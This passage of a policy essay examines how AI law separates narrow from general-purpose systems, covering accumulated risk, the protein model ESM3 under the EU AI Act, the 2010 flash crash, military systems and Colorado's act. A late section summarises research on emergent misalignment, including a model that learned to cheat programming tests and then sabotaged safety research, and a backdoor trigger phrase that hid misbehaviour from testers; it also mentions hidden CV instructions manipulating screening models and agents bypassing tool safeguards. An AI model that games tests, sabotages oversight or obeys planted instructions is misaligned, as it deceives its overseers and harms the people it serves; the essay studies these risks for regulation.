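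The story is a thought experiment without probabilities. It also doesn't isolate the effect of accumulated harm very well, because a blackout across three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) makes a similar argument about people's everyday use of AI and also presents its scenario as an illustration, not evidence.

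Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives the example of COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but it is weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years.

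Financial crises may be a better comparison. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, uses them in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so individual shortfalls did not lead to stricter rules, and the system seemed sound until reserves were too low everywhere. Central banks now rely on stress tests to estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock. Vredenburgh wants researchers to develop ways to measure how vulnerable social systems are to AI.

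She also explains why caution about each decision may not prevent accumulated harm. Suppose each of 1,000 decisions to deploy an AI system adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. A regulator considering them one by one might reasonably approve them all, since each has a clear benefit and a tiny risk. But if the risks are independent, the chance of catastrophe from all 1,000 is about 9.5%. A rule against taking serious risks would allow each decision but forbid the whole series, and the rule doesn't specify which way to apply it.

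In a paper on AI risk, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne estimate the chance of human extinction by listing the ways humanity might survive AI. One is a technical plateau, in which AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity. Vredenburgh objected that widespread use of weaker AI could still make society fragile. In *AI Survival Stories – Responses to Critics*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that how a risk develops is separate from how it ends, since AI systems might gather power slowly and then destroy humanity all at once. They also say that their model already covers slow risks because it looks far ahead. If fairly weak AI led to extinction over hundreds of years, they would not call that a plateau, because the AI had proved powerful enough to destroy humanity.

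This is a serious objection to treating the two routes as separate kinds of catastrophe, particularly as Kasirzadeh's gradual route also ends with a sudden trigger. But the reply about the plateau is largely a matter of definition. To estimate the chance of a plateau in this sense, a forecaster would have to know whether fairly weak AI could slowly cause a collapse, which is the point in dispute. The distinction is still useful to regulators, because the two routes require them to watch different things. Kasirzadeh proposes central oversight of the most advanced models to prevent a sudden catastrophe. To detect accumulated harm, she proposes a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings. She does not say how the network would know that society was close to a dangerous threshold. Without some measure of that, it could raise the alarm too often or never.

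Existing incident-reporting laws are not designed to detect this kind of build-up. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of California's SB 53 with the EU AI Act that found no mechanism for adding up related incidents that are each too small to report, and no duty to report near misses. They found the same gaps in the other jurisdictions they studied. A hundred small failures with a common cause could therefore go unnoticed, especially if some involved chatbots and others narrow systems that a different authority supervises.

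## Can a narrow system cause a catastrophe?

Stricter duties for general-purpose models make the most sense if only those models can contribute to a catastrophe. Schwab and colleagues take roughly this view in the introduction to their survey of twenty jurisdictions, where they say that recent general-purpose models carry risks that narrow systems do not, including meaningful help towards biological weapons. By contrast, *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that ESM3, a model that works only with proteins, could make parts of a biological attack easier, and that its provider should have the same duties as providers of the most powerful chatbots.

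Some of this disagreement is about definitions. Bengio and colleagues, for example, count the protein model AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose. Anyone who classifies all such models as general-purpose can say that narrow AI poses no biological risk. But the EU's guidelines do not classify them that way, so the definition affects whether a provider has to assess the risk.

### What a protein model does

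A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. ESM3's developers took billions of proteins, hid some of the information about each one's amino acid order, folded shape and function, and trained the model to fill in the gaps. A scientist can enter what they know, such as part of the chain and a few keywords for the function, and the model proposes the rest.

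*ESM3*, a description by Biohub, the research organisation that has since acquired the model's developer, mentions medicines and plastic-degrading enzymes as possible uses. It also describes an experiment with the protein that makes some jellyfish glow. The developers had the model design new versions, then made and tested 96 of them in a laboratory. One that was unlike any natural protein glowed, but 50 times more faintly than natural versions. They used the model to develop that design further, tested another 96 versions, and found several about as bright as natural ones. The brightest differs from its nearest known relative at 96 of its 229 positions.

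Somebody could use the same ability to design something harmful. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Halstead, 2024) contrasts this danger with the one usually associated with chatbots, which is that they might help a novice do what experts can already do. A biological tool might help an expert do what nobody can do yet. *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025) also argues that biological models could make an attack or a laboratory accident far more destructive.

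### How much could ESM3 add to the risk?

Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They based these judgements on the model's documentation and did not test them. They acknowledge that one step combines several large practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, getting into a laboratory and avoiding detection.

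Sceptics think those obstacles matter most. Peppin, Reuel, Casper and others argued in a January 2025 paper, as summarised by Qureshi and colleagues, that today's biological tools are highly capable but unlikely to add much to real-world risk, and that there are few good models of the risk to test them against. ESM3 only produces a design. Someone still has to make the protein, find out whether it works in a living body and turn it into a weapon. Even the glowing protein, a well-studied protein whose success was easy to see, took a trained team two rounds of laboratory work.

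Qureshi and colleagues reply that a tool can be dangerous without overcoming every obstacle, because making several steps easier raises the chance of completing them all. As with the five-step attack described earlier, small gains at each step multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that each of seven independent steps has a 50% chance of success. A tool that raises four of them to 60% roughly doubles the chance of completing all seven, from 0.8% to 1.6%.

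Now suppose the laboratory work, one of the three steps the tool does not help with, has only a 1% chance of success. The tool still doubles the overall chance, but only from about 0.016% to 0.032%. Even a tool that made the other six steps certain could not raise the overall chance above 1%. One side may therefore be right that the tool doubles the risk, and the other that the risk remains very small. Whether a doubling from such a low level justifies legal duties depends on how many people might try and how many people they could kill.

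The evidence from 2026 mostly supports the sceptics about current models. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), a review for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, found that large biological models still did poorly on cases unlike their training data, particularly when predicting the effects of viral mutations. Automated laboratories could run particular procedures but could not handle a human researcher's range of tasks. But the experts Teran interviewed expected that within two to five years, models might design molecules, have them tested automatically and learn from the results in a continuous cycle. That could remove much of the need for laboratory expertise, which is the main obstacle the sceptics point to.

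Teran also reports that tools built for one task still beat large biological models at that task. If so, the most dangerous tool for a step of an attack might be narrower than ESM3, and a regulator that looked only for broad models could miss it.

### The version anyone can download

ESM3 comes in three sizes. Qureshi and colleagues focus on the smallest because anyone can download it and run it on their own computer. Users can reach the larger two only through an online service, which filters requests for safety.

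Developers took the most care to limit what the small open version learned. They removed 10.6 million sequences related to viruses and to organisms and toxins that the US government lists as dangerous, along with 14% of the keywords that users could enter. They then compared the model's predictions about mutations in viral proteins with laboratory results, using a correlation that would be 1 if the model ranked every mutation correctly. The correlation was 0.17 for the filtered model and 0.28 for a similar model trained without the filter. A simple table of how often one amino acid replaces another does about as well as the filtered model. For non-viral proteins, the filter lowered the correlation only from 0.46 to 0.45.

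This weakens the case for treating the open version as a serious threat. Qureshi and colleagues assume that all three sizes have the same core functions, but the open version seems to have lost much of its ability in the area of most concern. The larger versions perform better, but access to them is restricted.

Further training may undo the effect of such a filter. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) describes a similar precaution in Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. Its developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data, and the model did poorly on tests involving human viruses. Its predictions improved when some of Bloomfield's co-authors trained it further on the kind of data the developers had left out. A developer can prevent such training on its own servers but not on copies that people have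 downloaded.

Few developers of biological AI tools take precautions. The 2026 safety report by Bengio and colleagues cites two surveys. The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools found that 23% of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those were fully open source. The other survey, by the research institute Epoch AI, found that only 3% of 375 biological models had any safeguards. That 3% may be less worrying than it sounds, because many biological models are harmless and need no safeguards. The share of high-risk tools with safeguards would be more useful, but it can't be calculated from these two figures. The index also rates what a tool might contribute to misuse, not the chance that anyone will carry out an attack.

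### ESM3 under the EU AI Act

The Commission's test for general-purpose models has two parts: training compute above 10²³ FLOP, and output in the form of language or pictures. Qureshi and colleagues say that even the smallest ESM3 passes the compute test, with 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is a mistake. That figure belongs to the largest version, for which Biohub also gives a total of just over 10²⁴. The paper's own numbers for the smallest, 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, would imply only about 6.5 × 10²¹, and even that is too high because the developers trained the open version on about 320 billion tokens. The usual rule of thumb gives these totals:

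| Version | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²³? | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, open | 1.4 billion | 320 billion | 2.7 × 10²¹ | No | Free download |
| Medium | 7.7 billion | 550 billion | 2.5 × 10²² | No | Online service |
| Large | 98.5 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Online service |

The open version is below the threshold by a factor of about 37, so it fails both parts of the Commission's test. The largest version fails only the part about language.

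Hopkins thinks the largest version might pass that part too. The guidelines do not require "language" to be human language, and a model that arranges amino acids into working proteins could be said to write in the language of proteins. Qureshi and colleagues find this reading unlikely, because the Commission's reasons for the criterion, and its mention of speech, point to human language. Their reading seems stronger. If any meaningful sequence of symbols were a language, chess moves would be one, and the Commission lists a chess model among those that are not general-purpose.

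Hopkins's second argument is stronger. Because the Act's definition overrides the test, a model that fails the test can still qualify, in exceptional cases, by displaying "significant generality". Neither the Act nor the guidelines specify whether generality within one field is enough. ESM3 can predict a protein's shape, design a sequence to fit a shape, and label what a protein does. Lawyers may see all three as protein analysis, even though biologists may consider them quite different tasks.

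The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose but impose no duties themselves, can support either reading. One recital treats models with at least a billion parameters and large training sets as general, and even the open ESM3 fits that description. The next gives models that generate text, audio, images or video as typical examples of general models, which suggests that lawmakers had much broader models in mind.

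Hopkins also proposes counting narrow biological models as general if their outputs can feed into other tools. This definition would be too broad. A bank can feed a credit score into software that sets interest rates or detects fraud, but that does not make the scoring model general-purpose.

If ESM3 did qualify as general-purpose, the Commission could consider designating it as a model with systemic risk, even though it was trained with well under 10²⁵ FLOP. The criteria for designation mention biological sequences as a type of input or output, so lawmakers evidently expected some general-purpose models to handle them. The Commission would still have to find that ESM3's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models. ESM3 designs proteins far better than an ordinary chatbot but cannot write a letter, so the decision might depend on whether the Commission compared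 the models overall or only in biology.

The Act's high-risk tier does not fill the gap because, as Halstead points out, it depends on a system's intended use, and no developer of a protein model intends it for making weapons. The Act entirely exempts models developed solely for scientific research, although Hopkins says this exemption does not cover the largest ESM3 model, which is available commercially. The provider of ESM3 probably has no duty under the Act to assess whether the model could help somebody build a weapon.

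### Wider legal definitions

The Commission could act most quickly by revising its guidelines, which doesn't require new legislation. Qureshi and colleagues suggest dropping the language criterion or adding a test for models that perform many tasks within one field. However, dropping the criterion while keeping the threshold of 10²³ FLOP would extend the presumption to the largest ESM3 model, whose provider already controls access, but not to the version that anyone can download.

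An amendment to the Act could go further and let the Commission designate any model that meets the criteria for systemic risk, whether or not it is general-purpose. This would take longer, but it is the only one of these changes that would also cover a dangerous single-task tool.

US President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a separate threshold for biology, requiring developers to report on models trained primarily on biological sequence data with more than 10²³ FLOP. When Halstead examined the threshold in 2024, only three publicly known models appeared to exceed it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Halstead thought compute might be a poor way to identify dangerous biological tools because they differ so much from one another. A small model that predicts one dangerous property could pose a greater risk than a large one that predicts many harmless ones.

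Any wider definition would also cover a different group of developers. A handful of large companies build the leading chatbots, while many research groups in different countries build biological tools, often cheaply, and publish them because that is normal in their field. A university laboratory may have nobody to write the safety reports that a company like OpenAI can produce, and a group that found the rules too burdensome could publish from another country.

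Biological tools are also harder to test than chatbots. A company can check whether a chatbot reveals dangerous information that experts already know, but to check whether a biological tool could design something worse than any known virus, testers might have to generate the design and then build it. Halstead therefore recommends that governments begin by reviewing published research for signs of dangerous capabilities and keep the results confidential. Such a review creates no new hazard, but it can find only capabilities that researchers have already noticed and published.

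### Controls on data, access and DNA

Bloomfield and colleagues propose controlling the data instead of the model. They sort biological data into five levels by how much a model might learn from it about dangerous properties of viruses. The lowest level contains the vast majority of data and would have no restrictions. The highest contains laboratory findings about changes that make potential pandemic viruses more harmful. Researchers could run their programs on the most sensitive data inside a secure computing system and take out only results that somebody had checked. Health researchers in England and elsewhere already use patient records in this way, although these systems have not had to support the training of very large models.

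An advantage of the proposal is that nobody needs to decide whether a model is narrow or general. It could also make it safer to publish models openly, since people who downloaded one would find it harder to get the data needed to restore what its developers had left out. But the proposal assumes that models need detailed experimental results to learn the most dangerous things. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already use genetic sequences alone to predict how well viruses will survive and spread, and that they would need to revise their levels if this approach proved good enough. Their controls would apply mainly to new data, because data already on thousands of computers is very hard to withdraw. They would also lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, when sharing it quickly can save lives.

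Under managed access, the model stays on its provider's servers. The provider can check who its users are, refuse some requests and cut off anyone who misuses the service, as it can with the larger versions of ESM3. How well this protects the public depends on how well the provider secures the model. Teran mentions reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic had reserved for selected cybersecurity partners, was accessed without authorisation within days of its announcement. Keeping a model private can also make it harder for outsiders to find out what it can do. Researchers in poorer countries may be refused access because they lack the right institutional affiliation, and a company can present keeping its model private as a safety measure when its reasons are commercial.

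Another safeguard is to screen orders for DNA. People who want to build a biological agent from a computer design usually need DNA, and many order it from specialist companies. Some of these companies check orders against known dangerous sequences, but in the United States this is largely voluntary. In February 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would require companies to screen orders and verify their customers' identities. This would make an attack harder whether the attacker had used a protein model, a chatbot or a textbook. However, an AI tool might design something that works like a known danger but has a quite different sequence, so screening would eventually have to predict what an unfamiliar sequence does.

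Screening and data controls look like better first steps than expanding the definition of general-purpose AI to include protein models. They address the biological danger directly, and their value doesn't depend on whether ESM3 is the model that poses it. Developers should still be required to assess their most capable tools before publishing them, because nobody can recall a file that people have already downloaded.

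### The flash crash of 2010

A single biological tool might help somebody cause harm. In financial markets, many narrow programs acting together have also done serious damage that nobody intended. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% for the day fell another 5% or 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly.

The two federal agencies that regulate securities and futures published their explanation that September. An investment company had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value followed a leading share index. Its target rate was 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them to one another. That increased trading volume, so the program sold faster.

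In a simplified example, traders exchange 100,000 contracts in one minute, and the program tries to sell 9,000 in the next. If trading firms then pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 200,000, the program tries to sell 18,000, even though no new investor wants to buy. In one 14-second period, the high-speed firms actually traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their own holdings by only about 200.

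The trouble spread to individual shares as other firms' software stopped trading or withdrew its offers. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then stopped trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. The authorities later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices that differed by at least 60% from those shortly before.

The official account is incomplete. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He later pleaded guilty, but how much his orders contributed is disputed. Either way, the selling program followed its users' instructions, and a test of that program alone would probably have found nothing wrong. Many of the programs followed fixed rules, and some might not meet a modern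 legal definition of AI.

Most prices recovered the same afternoon, so the crash was not a catastrophe. It is better evidence that simple programs can disrupt a market quickly than that they can cause lasting harm. A similar chain of reactions in a power grid could do more damage, because pausing the software would not repair a burnt-out transformer.

Regulators responded by introducing pauses in trading when an individual share's price moves too far, and by requiring brokers to check orders against risk limits before sending them to an exchange. These rules don't require anyone to classify the software, and they would apply equally if a trading firm replaced its program with a general-purpose model. A rule based only on each program's breadth or training compute would not have addressed the danger, which came from how the programs reacted to one another.

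### Military systems

Software that identifies military targets can be as narrow as software that sorts photographs, but its mistakes can kill people. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private company operates them. Lawmakers justified this exemption by noting that the EU's treaties leave national security to member states and arguing that international law is a more suitable basis for regulating military AI.

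The exclusion depends on how a system is used, so it covers both a simple image classifier and a system built on a frontier model. If a company sells the same image-recognition system to an army and a police force, the Act can apply to the police version. But a risk assessment for the police would not necessarily help the army, because the conditions and the consequences of an error are so different.

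In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British aircraft and a US Navy aircraft, killing three crew members. The Patriot system detects, identifies and engages threats in the air. A review for the US Department of Defense found that the batteries had operated largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. This resembles the automation bias that psychologists had observed in cockpit simulators, but the Patriot operators had much less time to think.

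A narrow system could contribute to a catastrophe even if it controls no weapons. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched several nuclear missiles. It had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real attack would involve many more missiles and reported the warning as a false alarm. Other officers and political leaders would have had to act before the error could start a war, so nobody knows how close it came to starting one. But a system with only one task made a mistake that could have contributed to millions of deaths.

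In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement does not distinguish between narrow and general AI, which is sensible because either could be connected to a launch system. But it does not mention the warning systems that inform such a decision, and a leader with a few minutes to respond might have to rely almost entirely on them.

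## Do systems stay on one side of the line?

The Soviet warning system kept the same task throughout its working life, but many newer systems do not. An employer can turn a general chatbot into a tool that only ranks job applicants, and a scientist can connect a general model to a set of narrow tools. Training a model for one task can also change how it behaves on others. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels research centre, points out that a system can move between the EU's risk tiers when somebody uses it for a new purpose, and that companies need to anticipate which changes will bring new duties.

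### A chatbot that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company instructs an ordinary subscription chatbot to score job applications from 0 to 100. Nobody has retrained the model, but the company's legal position may change because recruitment is a high-risk use in the EU. Under *Article 25*, in the European Commission's official copy as amended in July 2026, anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk counts as the provider of a high-risk system. Once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, a small firm could take on the duties of a software manufacturer just by giving a chatbot new instructions.

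The chatbot's original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must help the new provider by supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, explaining known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving access for testing. It has no such duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one.

Most chatbot providers will want to say that their systems are not for high-risk uses, partly to avoid a high-risk classification. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May, say that a general-purpose system may be high-risk from the start if its provider presents it as suitable for a wide range of uses and does not consistently exclude the high-risk ones. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the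 provider's advertising promotes them. For example, a company could not rely on a ban on recruitment in its terms if its website showed a recruiter using the system to rank CVs.

The employer's duties may therefore depend on how its supplier advertises the chatbot. If the supplier promotes it for recruitment, the supplier is the provider and the employer is a deployer. If the supplier consistently rules recruitment out, the employer becomes the provider and may get no help from the supplier. This gives employers a good reason to buy a product designed for recruitment, but an employer that overlooks the exclusion could end up with duties it cannot meet. The guidelines are a non-binding draft, and the final version may treat such cases differently.

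A software firm that builds a screening product on a language model and sells it is in a simpler position, because it is the provider of a high-risk system from the start. Article 25 requires the firm to agree in writing with the model's supplier on the information and technical access it needs. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if the models are open-source. It is hard to see how the requirement would work for a model that anyone can download without contacting its developer.

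### When retraining makes a new model

The software firm might also fine-tune the language model on past applications. The EU then has to decide whether the firm has become the provider of a general-purpose model as well as a screening system. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only in exceptional circumstances, when the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

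Take the model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens from the earlier comparison, which took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train. A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. If the firm has 50,000 applications of 2,000 tokens each and trains on them three times, it uses 300 million tokens:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) = 1.44 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

This is about 1/17,000 of the threshold. To reach it in a single pass, the firm would need 5 trillion tokens, or 2.5 billion applications.

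A firm that modifies a model often does not know how much compute the original developer used. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that the firm can then use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model carries systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP if it does not. A firm that crosses the line has to document only its changes and the new training data.

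The high threshold spares thousands of small firms from writing documentation for models they did not build. But compute is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes the one-third figure as an indicative criterion. The underlying question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A small amount of training on the right data can do that, as the earlier example of the DNA model Evo 2 suggests. The Commission could treat such a case as an exception, but a developer that relied on the FAQ would have little reason to expect it.

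### Colorado's test of use

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to tools that materially influence a decision, regardless of compute. It excludes some technology that communicates with consumers in natural language, but only if nobody has contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended the technology for use in a decision that the act covers, and an acceptable-use policy prohibits using its output in such a decision.

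The statute defines this exclusion by what the technology does, without mentioning how it works, although National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes it as an exclusion for general-purpose language models. A simple program that answers customers' questions from a fixed script could qualify. A language model that ranks applications and never communicates with applicants might not, even if it met the two conditions.

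In the chatbot example, the employer has configured the technology for hiring, so the exclusion no longer applies, regardless of the supplier's policy. The employer is a deployer and must give applicants the notices and rights described earlier. Unlike in the EU, it does not also take on the developer's duties, because the act exempts anyone who develops a tool purely for internal use. A software firm that adapted the chatbot and sold it to other employers would be a developer. The original supplier would generally not be a developer if an unaffiliated firm had changed the system's intended use.

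Colorado also defines a substantial modification as a deliberate change that materially alters the system's use. An employer can therefore make a substantial modification by rewriting an instruction, but retraining the whole model for the same use doesn't count as one. The act still requires developers to tell deployers about updates likely to affect performance in a way relevant to the intended use.

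The act excludes tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review, which leaves a gap. If a chatbot condenses a ten-page application to five lines and leaves out the candidate's most relevant job, it may decide the outcome without producing a score. A court might still include such a summary, because the act's wider test covers any "other inference" that materially influences a decision, but an applicant would have trouble finding out that the summary existed.

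### Is a fine-tuned model still general-purpose?

Wang and colleagues say that a general-purpose model remains general-purpose even after it is fine-tuned to make a single kind of prediction, because of how it is built. Someone who wants a conventional credit-scoring model to do a new task usually trains another one from scratch. Fine-tuning instead adjusts a model that already works, and the adjusted model still relies on the broad internal representation of language it acquired in its original training. A firm can fine-tune a model without knowing how it was built, and the original developer doesn't have to know what the firm will use it for.

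The difference can matter even if the product only produces scores. An applicant could hide a sentence in white text on a CV telling the software to give the highest score. Unlike a regression formula, a language model can follow instructions, and fine-tuning may not remove that ability. Testers should therefore check screening tools built on language models for this kind of manipulation.

But the fine-tuned model is a narrow system for many purposes. It has a stated task, so the employer can test it the same way as the lender's model described earlier. A rejected applicant needs the same explanation as one rejected by older software. Wang and colleagues' classification is useful for deciding what a developer should test and identifying who knows how the model works, but less useful for deciding what protection an applicant should have. Colorado and the EU's high-risk rules are therefore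 right to look at how the model is used instead.

A definition based on training methods has borderline cases, as one based on counting tasks does. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that developers sometimes adapt narrow models to related tasks too, and that some models trained on unlabelled text, such as BERT, do not generate fluent text.

### Agents that use narrow tools

A general-purpose agent can operate narrow tools without any change to the agent or the tools. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) argues that an agent and a biological tool together may have capabilities that are not apparent when evaluators test either alone. The brief comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers of general-purpose models.

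A protein model may be able to propose a molecule, but it cannot read the scientific literature, choose another program to check the result, or work out why a calculation failed. A language model can do much of that but may be poor at designing proteins. Scientists have usually chosen the tools, prepared data in the required format, written short programs to link one tool to the next, and interpreted the results themselves. An agent could take over these jobs, then use the results to improve the design and start again.

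The Forum warns that an agent might let untrained people use tools that only specialists can use now, and might help specialists design something they could not have designed with separate tools. Agents may also weaken the safeguards on narrow tools. The brief suggests that an agent could help someone rebuild a restricted tool from published papers and open-source software, or restore abilities that its developers had removed. It also cites experimental work by the research organisation RAND suggesting that safeguards inside individual biological tools are unlikely to be sufficient, because agents may ignore, bypass or disable them.

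The evidence is still limited. Another RAND study cited in the brief found that agents could already select and operate several biological tools at a basic level, but that is far from showing they could carry out a dangerous project. The Forum calls its own findings preliminary, and much of the brief reports what experts consider possible without estimating how likely it is. The laboratory obstacles in the previous section would also remain.

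The Forum's members also have an interest in how governments respond. The brief says that no single entity can manage these risks, and it recommends measures such as DNA screening that would fall partly on other industries. Both points are reasonable, but acting on them would also spread the cost of making the members' products safe. However, a trade body gains little by saying that its members' products could defeat other developers' safeguards, so that claim deserves some weight.

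Reclassifying one component would not solve this problem. If the EU decided that a protein model was general-purpose, its provider would have new duties, but testing the protein model alone would still miss what an agent could do with it. The provider of a frontier model already has to assess systemic risks from the model's use, which could include testing it with biological tools. But the provider cannot test it with tools that do not exist yet, and someone may build the agent on an open model whose provider has no such duty. A user may also connect the agent and the tools for just an afternoon, leaving no product for a regulator to classify.

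The Forum recommends testing agents and tools together. It also recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many actions, such as running programs and retrieving data, because each request may look harmless on its own. Developers could require human approval before an agent uses the riskiest tools. These measures can work when the agent runs on a company's servers, but a user who runs an open model at home can avoid all of them.

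### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on one narrow task could make it behave badly on unrelated ones. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and received code with an undisclosed security flaw. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or AI.

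The researchers then asked the model open questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were "misaligned", a label that covered dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The 20% partly reflects the choice of questions, since the rate was about 6% on a larger set chosen in advance. Another language model graded the answers, so the exact rates also depend on how it classified them.

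In the control experiments, models trained on secure code did not show the effect, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. Another model was trained on the same insecure code, but with users explaining that they needed it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. It gave almost no misaligned answers. The effect seems to depend on the original examples showing an assistant secretly giving users something harmful. A model trained to comply with harmful requests did so far more often than the insecure-code model, which still refused many such requests but gave more harmful answers to innocent questions.

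The effect was much weaker in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and almost absent in the smaller GPT-4o mini. In a later version of the study, published in *Nature* in January 2026, the rate reached about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. Less capable models can also be susceptible. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the effect in models with only half a billion parameters. Using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports, they found that up to 40% of some models' answers were misaligned.

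OpenAI researchers offered a partial explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found a pattern of activity inside the model associated with morally dubious characters in its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthened this pattern. The model gave more misaligned answers when the researchers artificially strengthened the pattern and fewer when they suppressed it. On this account, narrow training can have broad effects because it is easier for the model to adopt a general character than to learn an exception for one subject. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the change.

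All these researchers deliberately chose bad training data. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) came closer to ordinary development. Its researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming exercises where cheating was possible. Once it had learned to cheat, it also sometimes tried to sabotage safety research. Standard safety training made it behave well in conversations but not when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the wider misbehavior, which fits the result for the computer-security class.

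Most fine-tuning does not use data like this, and a firm that trains a model on accurate records has no particular reason to expect the effect. But Wang and colleagues cite Betley's study as evidence that changes after training are often unpredictable, which adds to their doubts about testing only the original model.

### When a new label is enough

The law can handle a change of purpose by reclassifying the system, because an employer that uses a chatbot for hiring has made a decision that leaves evidence, and regulators already know what to require of a hiring tool. New York's experience suggests that regulators may still have trouble finding such employers, but a better definition would not solve that problem.

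Emergent misalignment can occur without a system changing category. The insecure-code model was general-purpose before and after its training, and its task was still programming. The training would also be far too small to meet the EU's one-third guideline. If each of the 6,000 examples had 500 tokens, the whole set would have 3 million tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model above would need more than a million times as many to cross the threshold. Colorado's duty to report updates would probably not cover the change either, because a coding assistant does not make decisions about people and the duty covers only performance relevant to the intended use.

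Article 25 of the EU AI Act could help with high-risk systems. Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to one becomes its provider, so a firm that retrained a hiring tool might have to assess it again. But that assessment would naturally focus on hiring, and a coding assistant outside the high-risk tier would not need one.

A better rule would require developers to repeat a short set of general safety tests after any retraining, however little compute it used and whatever the new task. The tests would take little work, since eight questions were enough to reveal the problem in GPT-4o, but they would miss some problems. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. About half of its answers to the eight questions were misaligned when the phrase was included, but fewer than one in 1,000 were without it, so a tester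 who did not know the phrase would probably have approved the model.

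## What could the law use instead of the narrow/advanced line?

A rule that developers must retest their models after retraining still needs to define which developers and models it covers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, found that most of the rules require similar things, such as assessing a model's dangerous capabilities and publishing a safety plan, but differ over what to govern. A legislator who did not want to rely on how many tasks a model can do could use at least five other triggers: what people use the system for, the compute used to train it, its test results, its developer's spending, and separate thresholds for each kind of danger.

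### Criteria for a legal definition

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) derives six requirements for legal definitions from EU and US law and from good legislative practice. A definition should not cover cases that need no regulation (over-inclusiveness) or miss cases that do (under-inclusiveness). It should be precise enough to settle whether a case falls under it and clear enough for non-experts to understand. Companies and courts should be able to apply it with little effort, using information they normally have. It should also be flexible enough to accommodate technical change.

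These requirements often conflict. A threshold such as "trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP" is precise but may be out of date in two years. A court would struggle to apply a criterion such as "able to help an amateur build a weapon", even though it will still describe the danger in twenty years.

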